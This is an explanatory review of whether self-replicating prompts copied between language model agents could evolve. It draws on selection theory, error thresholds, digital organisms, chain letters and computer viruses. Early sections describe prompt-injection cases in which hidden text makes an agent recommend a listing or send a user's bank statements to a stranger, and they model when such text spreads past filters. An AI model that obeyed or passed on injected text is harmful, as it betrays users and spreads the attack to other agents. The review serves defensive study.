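# Can self-replicating prompts evolve? Variation and selection in text copied by language model agents

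## What would count as evolution in a copied prompt

A self-replicating prompt is text that leads the language model reading it to put the same text, or a working version of it, where other models will read it. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a prompt is any text it receives that shapes what it does next, such as a user's question, the standing instructions of the company that runs the service, or a document that someone wants summarised. Many people now run these models as agents, which can open files, send email, post messages and take many steps in a row with little supervision. Agents often read what other agents write, so text can spread between them. Viruses and chain letters spread by getting their hosts to copy them, and viruses also evolve. Whether a self-replicating prompt could evolve depends on how faithfully models copy it, what happens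 to the errors, and whether some versions leave more copies than others.

### Prompts, agents and injected instructions

A model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in a web page, document or email in the hope that a model will treat it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing and gives some everyday examples. In one, a user asks an agent to find an apartment, and hidden text in a listing causes the agent to recommend that listing regardless of what the user wanted. In another, a user asks an agent to deal with overnight email, and one of the messages causes it to send bank statements to a stranger.

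In both cases the injected text takes effect but is not passed on. It becomes self-replicating if it also causes the agent to write it out again where another agent will read it, such as in a message or a shared file. An agent that reads the text and may pass it on is a host, and each passage from one host to the next is a hop. The text may change during a hop, because an agent may quote it, shorten it, or restate it in its own words. The text doesn't have to be hostile, since an agent may also pass on something it takes to be useful.

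### The conditions for natural selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection that are general enough to cover text: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. These conditions do not require genes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. Nor do they require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

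The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found the last of these conditions too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring this generation, and height is heritable, the population grows taller even if height brings no advantage in the next generation. Offspring must inherit the trait, but not necessarily their parents' reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, therefore defined evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to inherited variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates. Lewontin's later version, summarised in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, likewise requires only that the variation be partly heritable.

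A recipe shows why each condition matters. Suppose a hundred neighbours each own a card with a recipe for lentil soup, and fifty of the cards include lemon juice. Guests who like the soup copy the card. Over a season, guests make three copies of each lemon card and two of each plain card, and the owners throw the old cards away. Lemon cards go from 50% of the total to 60% after one season, 69% after two and 77% after three.

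If every card started with lemon, the cards would multiply but the recipe would stay the same. If guests wrote the recipe from memory and tossed a coin to decide whether to include lemon, the lemon cards would still leave more copies, but about half of each new batch would lack lemon, so the advantage would never build up. If guests copied both kinds equally often, the share of cards with lemon would stay near half, apart from chance variation.

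Godfrey-Smith points out that inheritance requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from their generations. A text that loses a third of its words each time it is copied can still meet this condition. The variation need not be random either, so a language model's rewordings can count even though they aren't random in the way that genetic mutations are.

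### The error threshold

Copying errors supply the variation that selection works on, and they also destroy what selection has favoured. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the balance between these effects for the first self-copying molecules. Take a message of L symbols, and let u be the chance that the copier gets any one symbol wrong. If errors strike each symbol independently, the chance that a whole copy comes out identical to the original is

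Q = (1 − u)^L

This is the copy fidelity, which Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, called the quality factor. Now suppose that the original leaves s copies in the time that a mutant leaves one. Only a fraction Q of those s copies are still the original, so it holds its own against its mutants only if

sQ > 1

The error threshold is the error rate at which sQ equals one. Above it, selection can no longer keep the message intact, even if the original is much better at getting copied than any single mutant. The formula assumes that every mutant is inferior and that none turns back into the original.

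If a virus has a genome of 10,000 letters and an error rate of one per 10,000 letters copied, then u = 0.0001 and an average copy contains one error. Q is then about 0.37, so s must exceed about 2.7. This error rate is at the high end of the typical range for RNA viruses, which *Viruses in astrobiology* puts at one error per million letters to one per ten thousand. Even if s is well above 2.7, most of the population will be mutants. In Eigen's model, the original settles at a share of (sQ − 1)/(s − 1) of the population, which is about 16% when s = 4.

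The longest message that selection can maintain is roughly ln(s)/u symbols, so the limit grows slowly with the advantage s. Raising s from 2.7 to 10 only takes the virus from 10,000 letters to about 23,000. Better copying helps much more, since halving the error rate u doubles the limit. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, regard an error rate of 1% as optimistic for early molecules, and at that rate the limit is about 100 letters.

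A population can cross the threshold without dying out. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) distinguish the two outcomes in *Quasispecies Made Simple*. In one example, a fast type leaves three offspring and a slow type leaves two, but the fast type is twice as prone to damaging errors. When errors damage half of the fast type's offspring and a quarter of the slow type's, each leaves 1.5 true copies of itself. With slightly more error, the slow type takes over while the population keeps growing. By analogy, careless copying could eliminate a prompt's most effective version while a less effective but more error-tolerant version keeps circulating.

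Perfect copying also rules out continued evolution. With Q = 1, selection can still act on the versions that exist at the start, but once the best has displaced the rest, no variation remains. Eigen called this the extreme of a selection process and considered it useless for further evolution. By the same analysis, evolution is fastest when fidelity is only a little above the minimum. The same is true of computers, which can easily make exact copies. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) applies this reasoning to models that duplicate their own files. If agents forwarded a prompt with an ordinary copy command, it could reach any number of hosts without evolving.

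### Where text departs from the model

Eigen's formula treats a message as a row of symbols, each right or wrong. This suits text badly, because a paraphrase can replace every word and still have the same effect. If a copier changes one word in a hundred, the formula gives Q of about 0.05 for a 300-word text, so the original would need a twentyfold advantage to survive. But an average copy would have only three altered words, which would make no difference in most texts.

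Biologists met a version of this problem in RNA, where many different sequences fold into the same working shape. Their remedy was to count the copies that still function. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, write Λ for the share of altered copies that work as well as the original, and the condition becomes

Q + Λ(1 − Q) > 1/s

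When Λ is zero, this is Eigen's condition again. When Λ is large, the required advantage can be much smaller. If only one copy in a hundred is identical to the original but half of the altered copies still work, the left side is 0.505 and an advantage of 2 is enough. Eigen's condition would require an advantage of more than 100.

In molecules, the gain is real but limited. Szilágyi and colleagues report that counting function instead of exact sequence raises the tolerable error rate per letter from 0.033 to 0.053 for one RNA enzyme and from 0.042 to 0.144 for another. In *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin of Life*, Saakian, Biebricher and Hu (2011) calculate a shift of only a few percent for the kinds of harmless mutation they consider realistic. The gain is limited because changes occur whether or not they preserve function. If each change has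 a 90% chance of being harmless, and the changes do not affect one another, a copy with fifty of them has about a 0.5% chance of still working.

A language model that paraphrases chooses its word changes together to preserve the meaning, so fifty changes may be as safe as one. The ceiling found for RNA therefore probably does not apply to text, and how much change a prompt can absorb has to be measured. Models may also repair errors, such as a misspelling that an earlier host introduced. Bull and colleagues show that if mutants can turn back into the original, the original never disappears entirely and there is strictly speaking no threshold, although when repair is rare the population behaves much as if there were one.

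A text that still works after being paraphrased may not pass on its particular differences, however. If a model rewrites every version of a text in the same house style, the text may keep working, but the differences between versions disappear after one copy, so selection has nothing to accumulate. Researchers therefore have three separate things to measure: how many copies are identical, how many still work, and how many carry the particular differences of their own parent. The last is hardest to measure for what a 2026 paper calls a mind virus, an idea or goal that leads the agent adopting it to pass it to other agents, because an idea has no fixed wording to compare.

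### When a prompt spreads

The error threshold concerns competition between versions. Whether any version spreads at all depends on an absolute number: how many new hosts each host produces. If a host brings the text before c other agents, and each of them becomes a host with probability p, the text spreads only if

c × p > 1

Epidemiologists use the same product for diseases, and it corresponds to the rule in Bull and colleagues that a population goes extinct when even its best type leaves fewer than one successor on average. If each host writes to 20 agents that do not yet carry the text, and 4% of them take it up, the product is 0.8, and a hundred hosts shrink to about eleven after ten hops. At 6% the product is 1.2, and the same hundred grow to about 620, as long as there are enough new agents to reach. These are averages, and a text with a product above one can still die out early by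 chance. The probability p includes only hosts that can pass the text on in turn, which excludes copies that no longer work.

A filter, such as a scanner, a warning or a model's trained refusal, lowers p. A filter that stops half of all transmissions would reduce 1.2 to 0.6.

Spread and evolution can each occur without the other. A text that agents copy exactly may spread widely and never change. Two versions with products of 0.9 and 0.6 are both dying out, but the 0.9 version makes up a growing share of the remaining copies, which is selection. The combination of spread and evolution matters most when products are close to 1, where a small inherited difference could determine whether a version dies out.

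### Selection, breeding, drift and mutation bias

Change in a population of texts is easy to observe, but at least four processes can produce it, so change alone does not show evolution by natural selection. The recipe cards can illustrate all four.

Selection is what happened with the lemon. Guests preferred the soup, so they copied those cards more often, and the copies kept the lemon.

In breeding, someone scores the variants and chooses which to copy, as when a cookery editor cooks every soup recipe and prints the best one for the next round. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no importance in biological theory, and the mathematics is the same for both. For prompts, the distinction matters in practice. A bred text gets better at whatever the breeder scores, which may have little to do with getting copied, and it stops improving when the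 scoring stops. Engineers improve bus schedules this way, using a program that varies and scores them, although, as Hintze observes, a schedule cannot copy itself. A laboratory result in which software chose the winners is evidence that the text can vary usefully, but much weaker evidence that it would evolve if left alone.

Drift is change that selection does not favour. If lemon does nothing for the taste, but the cards that include it happen to belong to people who give large parties, lemon will spread anyway. For this reason Godfrey-Smith requires that the variation cause the difference in reproduction, and argues that no purely statistical criterion can replace this requirement. A trait can also seem to be favoured by selection when it is only copied along with a useful one. If the most popular lemon card also misspells "cumin", the misspelling will spread even though it did not help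 the card spread.

Mutation bias comes from the copier. Suppose one guest in ten, on reading "half a teaspoon of salt", writes "a pinch", and nobody ever makes the opposite change. After ten rounds of copying, about 65% of the cards say "a pinch", even if both versions are copied equally often. The trend is steady and repeatable, so it would look like adaptation to an outsider. This bias is the most likely source of false alarms with language models, which have strong stylistic habits and may push any text they rewrite in the same direction.

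Bias can also hide selection. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier people have more children and wealth is strongly heritable, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. If these tendencies cancel out, the population does not change. Similarly, a text that stays stable may still be under selection.

Researchers can separate selection from copying bias and drift by first running chains in which every copy gets exactly one successor. No version can leave more copies than another in these chains, so selection cannot act. Changes that recur across chains indicate bias, and changes that differ from chain to chain are drift. If versions are then allowed to compete and one spreads more than the chains predict, selection becomes a plausible explanation.

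### The three questions

Each case, from digital organisms to deployed agents, has to face the same three questions.

1. Do hosts copy the text? Similar text in two places is weak evidence, since two models given similar tasks may write similar things. A record of who read what, and what they then wrote, is much better.

2. Do copies inherit its changes? A change that appears at one hop has to turn up again in the copies made from that copy, more often than it does elsewhere.

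3. Do some variants spread more because of how they differ? This is the most demanding of the three, because it is a question about causes, and counting copies does not answer it.

An old experiment on RNA provides an example of a convincing answer to the third question. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and obtained a mutant that resisted a chemical which slows copying. Lewontin reports that with the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, while without it both doubled every 1.0 minutes. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, so neither luck nor a bias in the copying enzyme could explain it.

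## Digital organisms that copy themselves

Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies life by building lifelike systems, have run programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. The programs make copying errors and compete for memory and processor time. Like prompts, they are strings of symbols that have an effect when something reads them. They also leave a complete record of every copy and change, which most prompts do not.

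### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", held 60,000 instructions. Each organism was a program with its own block of the soup and its own simulated processor. Ray wrote only one of them, an 80-instruction program called the ancestor, which could copy itself and do nothing else.

The ancestor first searched memory for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then reserved a free block of that length and ran a routine that copied the ancestor's instructions into the block one at a time. Finally, it gave up control of the block, and the copy received its own processor and began to run.

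Ray's system introduced errors in three ways. It flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring carried a copying error. It flipped bits elsewhere in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also occasionally executed an instruction slightly wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one.

The soup was 80% full after about 400,000 instructions, with some 375 organisms in it. At that point a routine called the reaper began to free memory. It kept the organisms in a queue, with newborns at the bottom, and killed the one at the top. An organism moved up the queue when it executed an instruction that produced an error, and could move down when it executed certain difficult instructions correctly. Ray didn't set the programs a task or score them, but under these rules faulty programs died young, and even sound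 ones became more likely to die as they aged.

Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions. One kind began with a single flipped bit, which made the pattern in front of the ancestor's copying routine identical to the pattern that marked the end of the program. The mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce because Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, and they could use the copying routine of any neighbour close enough in memory. When hosts became scarce, the parasites failed to find a routine, generated errors and rose to the top of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered. A self-replicating prompt resembles this parasite more than the ancestor, because it has no copying machinery and depends on the model that reads it.

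Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and died out, whereas a parasite placed among ancestors persisted indefinitely. Later a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could coexist with the resistant hosts. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against those hosts, and none could invade. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they reset its processor so that it copied them from then on. These hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction cheaters that exploited this cooperation.

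Ray could put chosen programs together in a fresh soup and so test directly whether a variant spreads because of how it differs. The 51-instruction parasite succeeded against the same hosts on which close relatives failed, and luck or a bias in the copier would not easily explain that difference.

Tierra also seems to have reached the error threshold. In two long runs, the dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. This implies about 0.3 to 1.4 copying errors per offspring. Both communities died soon afterwards, and Ray suggested that their genomes had "melted".

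### Avida

In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept and recalls wanting a system for experiments like those biologists run on bacteria. Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created that system, Avida, in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added a way for organisms to earn extra processor time, and so reproduce faster, by performing computations.

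In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a function too complicated to arise in one step could evolve. The function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever their bits match and 0 elsewhere. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms on a grid. Their genome had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. During copying, the system replaced one instruction in 400 with a random one. It also inserted an extra instruction into 5% of copies and deleted one from 5%. About 80% of the ancestor's offspring were therefore exact copies. Each newborn replaced a neighbour or its own parent, which kept the population size constant. A run lasted 15,873 ancestral generations.

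The researchers rewarded organisms for performing any of nine logic functions. Performing the simplest doubled an organism's processing speed, and performing EQU, the most complex, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including at least one population for every function or pair withheld. EQU therefore evolved only when some simpler functions were also rewarded, but it did not depend on any particular one.

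Avida's records also showed how EQU evolved. In one population, it appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. One step before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer perform it. A lineage can thus reach an improvement through a worse version, provided that version survives long enough to leave a copy. If prompts evolve in a similar way, a complex new behaviour would be unlikely to appear unless simpler versions of it already helped the text to spread.

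In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) dropped the rising rewards and added parasites. Hosts could obtain resources by performing any of the nine functions, but a parasite that performed the same function could infect them and take 80% of their processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. Hosts escaped by switching to a new function. Returning to an old one rarely protected them, because parasites came to perform four or five functions each. The hosts' genomes also changed so that mutations that switched functions in a single step were more than ten times as common as in hosts that had evolved alone.

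To test whether it mattered that the parasites evolved in response to the hosts, the team replaced them with a fixed parasite population or with a replay of the parasites' changes from an earlier run. In both cases, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than they did with parasites that could evolve in response. Unlike these hosts, language models do not reproduce. They become resistant to a prompt when their developers retrain or replace them, so only the prompts could evolve by natural selection.

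### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida start from a human-written program. Other experiments start without one, so they are relevant to whether self-replicating text could arise without an author.

Fontana and Buss (1994), in *The Arrival of the Fittest*, simulated expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation in which every expression is a function that can take another expression as its input. The expressions collided at random, and each collision applied one to the other to produce a third. The simplest replicator is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, so applying it to itself yields another identity function. Expressions that copied themselves, or small groups that copied one another, readily came to dominate.

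In *What would be conserved if 'the tape were played twice'?*, Fontana and Buss inhibited self-copying and instead obtained self-maintaining organisations, sets of expressions whose collisions keep regenerating the set. These organisations could repair themselves after disturbances, and Fontana and Buss explained them without invoking natural selection. A group of messages could likewise keep reappearing among agents without evolving and without any one message being a replicator. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) replaced the expressions with text and the calculus with language models, in much smaller populations.

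Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and cut it in two again. Nothing rewarded copying. To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the whole soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one. They ran each of these setups 1,000 times:

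| Setup | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 rounds, with background mutation | about 40% |
| Random start, 16,000 rounds, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | about 50% |
| Random start, 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written replicator, 128 rounds | 22% |

The short runs show that replicators were rarely there from the beginning. Replicators also arose in the runs without mutation, so random changes to bytes were unnecessary. The 22% means that even a working replicator usually failed to take over. In half of its encounters it was the second program of the pair, and the first could destroy it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded from these controls that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

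A follow-up from the same Google team weakened that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single replicator by checking whether it still works after five rounds of copying. The ordinary soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Random sampling took about 29 million programs when all byte values were equally likely, but only about 450,000 when the researchers drew instructions half of the time. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator. It was necessary for one to spread, however, because when the team stopped programs from combining fragments that earlier programs had copied, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

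How easily replicators arise also depends on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that replicators took over in almost all runs within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a variant of the language. Either could take over a soup it was added to, but none arose from a random start in billions of executions. The researchers suspect that length is a major factor, though not the only one. For prompts, the equivalent would be the share of passages that lead a model to repeat them, which depends on the model. People can also write such passages deliberately, so evolution can begin without one arising by chance.

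### Worlds built for evolution

One objection is that these worlds prove little about any other, because their designers wanted evolution to happen. Ray thought real machine code was too brittle to support much evolution, since nearly every mutation breaks a program, so he designed a language to tolerate mutations. In Avida, the experimenters also chose which computations to reward. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them.

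A more general reply is that the designers supplied the conditions but not the adaptations. Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator, and built in neither parasitism nor resistance. In one run, programs lost the pattern that marked their end, and calculated their length by measuring the distance to a pattern in their middle and doubling it. In Avida, the 23 populations that evolved EQU did so by different routes, and their solutions depended on between 17 and 43 instructions.

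This reply is stronger for Tierra than for Avida's EQU experiment, in which the researchers set the reward for the function in advance. Avida's organisms copied themselves and nobody chose which ones would reproduce, but the reward scheme brings the experiment closer to breeding. The reply also does not show that evolution could occur in a world that nobody designed for it. Whether text passed between agents can evolve depends on whether the agents' working conditions happen to provide what Ray and Avida's designers had to build.

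Tierra and Avida execute every program by the same rules, whatever it contains. The simulated environment that Hintze built for self-copying language models likewise never inspects a genome. Language model agents treat text less uniformly. They run on different models with different standing instructions, and they usually choose their words partly at random, so one agent may pass on a text that another ignores. Filters also inspect the text itself. Selection can still occur, since a variant only has to do better on average, and even Tierra's processors were slightly unreliable. But small advantages would be harder to accumulate if they held for one model and not for the next.

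The experimenters also kept errors rare enough for most early offspring to be exact copies. Nobody sets the error rate for prompts. It depends on whether an agent forwards a text or summarises it, and could easily be too low or too high for evolution. Variation can also come from moving pieces of code between programs. Some of Tierra's parasites did this by copying carelessly, and Ray found that evolution could then continue even when the system introduced no mutations. Agents that combine passages from several documents might mix text in a similar way.

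Time is a more practical obstacle. At one hop a minute, a text would need 11 days to pass through as many generations as Avida's ancestor could in a run, and at one hop a day it would need 43 years. Simple adaptations may come much sooner. In Tierra, it took roughly 300,000 instructions to copy each of the 375 organisms once, so the parasites that appeared within a few million instructions evolved in perhaps ten or twenty generations. Population size matters too, because the populations in which EQU evolved so often had produced millions of genotypes, and a text with a few dozen hosts could produce very few variants in each generation.

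The remaining condition, that many mutations be survivable, is the one natural language meets most easily. Ray designed Tierra's language to meet it by using only 32 instructions and having programs locate code by matching patterns instead of giving exact addresses, which a small change would have made useless. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports that in Avida some mutations are neutral, most others are harmful or lethal, and a few are beneficial. A prompt can probably survive many more changes than a program, since a paraphrase can have the same effect as the original. But if most of those changes make no difference to what the reader does, selection cannot act on them. The useful changes alter how often agents pass the text on while leaving it intact enough to work, and a prompt's tolerance for change does not by itself show how common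 they are.

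## Chain letters and computer viruses outside the laboratory

Ray and the designers of Avida built their worlds so that programs could evolve. Texts and programs that cause their own copying have also spread through the postal service, Facebook and personal computers, which were built for other purposes. They met resistance there too: many people threw chain letters away, Facebook for a time kept posts very short, and antivirus companies sold programs that searched for and removed viruses.

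### Chain letters on paper

A chain letter contains a request to copy it and send the copies on, usually with a promise of good luck for those who do and a warning of bad luck for those who don't. According to VanArsdale (1998), a mathematician who collected several hundred chain letters, billions of these luck letters circulated in the century after 1900.

In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) tried to reconstruct the family tree of one such letter from 33 versions that Bennett had collected between 1980 and 1995. The versions averaged about 2,000 characters and together had 15 titles and 25 names for the supposed original author. Nearly all were faded photocopies of typescripts. The researchers inferred that people had photocopied each letter for several generations, until it was hard to read, and that someone had then retyped it and introduced new errors.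 The wording would therefore have stayed the same through several rounds of photocopying and changed when someone retyped the letter.

Geneticists usually compare sequences by lining up the passages that match. This method could not handle two letters whose sentences someone had rearranged, and it wrongly grouped three short letters together, because short texts have less room for differences. Bennett and colleagues used file compression instead. A compression program saves space by storing repeated passages only once, so if two letters share a lot of text, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two letters, and C(xy) is their size when compressed together, then

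relatedness = (C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)) / C(xy)

Identical letters score 1 and letters with nothing in common score 0. Two letters that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,250 bytes together score 0.6. The researchers used the scores for all pairs to build a tree and put its root near one of the oldest dated letters.

The best evidence of inheritance comes from unrelated changes that occur together. In one branch of the tree, the letters gained a story about a Californian woman's car, and the time between a man's receiving the letter and losing his wife changed from six days to 51. The two changes occur together in every letter of the branch except one, and nowhere outside it. It is very unlikely that several typists made both changes independently.

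The exception has the car story but also details otherwise found only in much older letters. Bennett and colleagues concluded that someone had probably combined two letters. Typists also kept the text consistent. In most of the older letters a general "lost his life". In later ones he "lost his wife", and "his death" further on in the text became "her death" to match. Photocopying could not have produced the second change, because it required understanding the first.

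*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019) criticises the method because compression measures every kind of similarity, whereas only changes that letters inherited from a common ancestor are informative about descent. Features that letters kept from the original can be misleading. The paper redraws the similarity scores as a network, a diagram that can show conflicting relationships. The network contains a few clear groups but does not look much like a tree. This is a good reason to distrust the finer branches, but a weaker objection to the car story and the 51 days, which are shared changes of the kind that are informative about descent.

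Bennett and colleagues also write that chain letters undergo natural selection, but their collection cannot establish this, because nobody knows how many times each version was copied. They found that the parts a letter needed to spread did not change, while unfamiliar names changed most. Recipients may have discarded letters with damaged instructions, which would be selection. But typists may also have corrected errors in passages that made sense and missed them in names, an effect that Bennett and colleagues mention. VanArsdale identified twelve types of luck letter that predominated in the United States one after another. He credits copying errors, offhand comments and "calculated innovations" with helping some of them to prevail, so some of the variation in chain letters was deliberate.

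### Copied posts on Facebook

Facebook kept the records that paper chain letters lack. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied text posts that users copied from their friends between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no button for sharing such posts then, so people pasted or retyped them, sometimes with edits. The researchers identified 4,087 widely copied texts, which accounted for over 460 million posts. Each of the 123 largest had more than 100,000 distinct versions.

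To trace descent, the researchers compared each post with earlier posts by that person's friends and treated the closest match as its parent. They counted a post identical to its parent as an exact copy and any other post as a mutation. For one text, which argued that nobody should die for lack of health care, 11% of copies introduced a change, so copy fidelity was 89%. The text's most common early form appeared more than 470,000 times. By Eigen's condition, a version with this fidelity can persist alongside its mutants if it leaves just 12% more copies than they do, and the advantage it needs is even smaller if many of the mutants work equally well.

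Copies inherited the changes too. When someone replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours" in the health care text, later copies in that branch kept the new wording. Treating the closest match as each copy's parent makes descent look somewhat tidier than it may have been, but it could not have produced long branches with the same wording if people had been rewriting the phrase at random. Similar text can also arise without inheritance. One post asked readers to add their place of birth, and many people independently produced the same version because they came from the same large city.

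It is harder to establish whether some versions spread better because of their wording. Adamic and colleagues first compared the posts with a neutral model, the Yule process, in which every copy has the same chance of being copied again and a fixed share of copies start new versions. When that share is small, the proportion of versions with at least y copies is close to 1/y. About one version in 100 reaches 100 copies, and one in 10,000 reaches 10,000, although none is better at spreading than any other. Of the 123 largest texts, 121 had a distribution of this general shape. The model also predicted fairly well how unevenly copies would be divided among a text's versions, given its mutation rate. Most changes therefore seem to have made little difference to how well a text spread, and a version's popularity alone is not evidence of selection.

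The fit is compatible with selection on a minority of changes, and the researchers found signs of it. Among versions of the same text, those with certain four-word phrases were often about twice as common as those without them, and sometimes nearly three times as common. Most of these phrases were requests to repost or conditions that many readers would meet. Versions that challenged readers to join the few who would pass the text on averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for versions overall. Some users had accidentally copied part of Facebook's page along with the text, and versions with one such fragment were a quarter as popular as those without it.

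These comparisons are weaker evidence than Spiegelman's experiment on RNA, because nobody assigned the phrases at random. People who added a challenge may have had more friends, or friends more willing to pass the text on. But each of the most successful phrases appeared in at least 20 different texts, so luck is unlikely to explain their success. People also carried phrases from one text to another. The challenge appeared in 144 texts, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had already used it elsewhere or had a friend who had.

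How well each version did also depended on its readers. Users turned the health care text into jokes about beer and into attacks on government health care. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted health care versions averaged −0.87, those who posted beer versions 0.22, and those who posted versions against taxes 0.97. The text had reached people to whom the original did not appeal. Users wrote these parodies and rebuttals deliberately, but they still count as heritable variation because they were made while passing the text on and other users copied them.

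One filter, Facebook's 160-character limit on posts, did stop such texts almost completely until April 2009. It left little room for both a message and a request to copy it. From November 2008, one chain letter circulated there only in fragments. The long texts began to spread when Facebook raised the limit, not by evolving shorter forms that fit within it.

### Viruses and their authors

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) dates the first ones to about 1980 and counts several thousand by 1993, most of them for personal computers running MS-DOS. The most common defence was the scanner, which compared a disk with a list of patterns taken from known viruses. Antivirus companies had to keep extending the list because dozens of new viruses could appear in a week.

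Spafford tested computer viruses against a list of properties that researchers associate with life. Viruses had some of these properties, such as storing a description of themselves. Self-reproduction was more doubtful, because the computer does the copying. Spafford compared a virus to the blueprints of a photocopier, which do not reproduce themselves when someone builds the machine and uses it to copy them. Viruses have no metabolism, since a computer would use the same energy to run a game.

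Spafford also thought that computer viruses do not evolve. Some had more than a dozen variants, but programmers had written the variants, often to get around antivirus programs or to cause different damage. Polymorphic viruses changed their form with every copy, but a programmer had designed the changes, which did not affect what the virus did. Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive.

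The blueprint argument applies equally to a self-replicating prompt, but the parasites in Tierra evolved without doing their own copying. Selection can also act on variants written by programmers. If scanners remove an old virus while a rewritten one keeps spreading, the outcome still meets Godfrey-Smith's definition. The limitation is the supply of variants. Spafford expected existing viruses to keep circulating for many years even if nobody wrote another one, but almost no new forms would have appeared without programmers.

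The same pattern held when the number of viruses was far larger. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that attackers created over 700,000 malicious programs in 2007 alone and that, as far as was known, people had engineered all of them. New versions mostly looked different from old ones but did the same things. The researchers thought someone could build malware that evolves, but they knew only of failed attempts.

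Like Ray, they considered machine code, the form of a program that a processor runs, too brittle for accidental evolution. In languages designed for artificial life, between several percent and several tens of percent of mutations leave a working program. Ordinary machine code tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of its content. Because so few altered copies still worked, these viruses needed almost perfect copying, which computers provided, and accidental variants were rare. In one case, a copy of the CIH virus was damaged in an inessential part but still spread, and most scanners missed it.

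### Macro viruses

In the mid-1990s, people began writing viruses as sets of macros for Microsoft Word. A macro is a small program stored in a document to automate a task, and it is more likely than machine code to keep working after a random change. Chess, in *Mushy Mutating Macros*, compared machine code to an eggshell, which cracks when its shape changes, and macros to a lump of clay. Macro languages are wordier, so damage is more likely to hit something unimportant, and many macro viruses carried several copies of the code that spread them. Chess reported that virtually all of the more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD had come from random corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran.

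Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* describes viruses that lost or gained whole parts as they spread. Rapi had a bug that made it leave some macros behind when a user saved a document in a certain way. The reduced virus still worked but soon lost more macros, until an infected document held a stable set of three instead of the original seven. If a random error changed one of the surviving macros early on, all three forms of the virus could inherit it, so one error could produce three new viruses.

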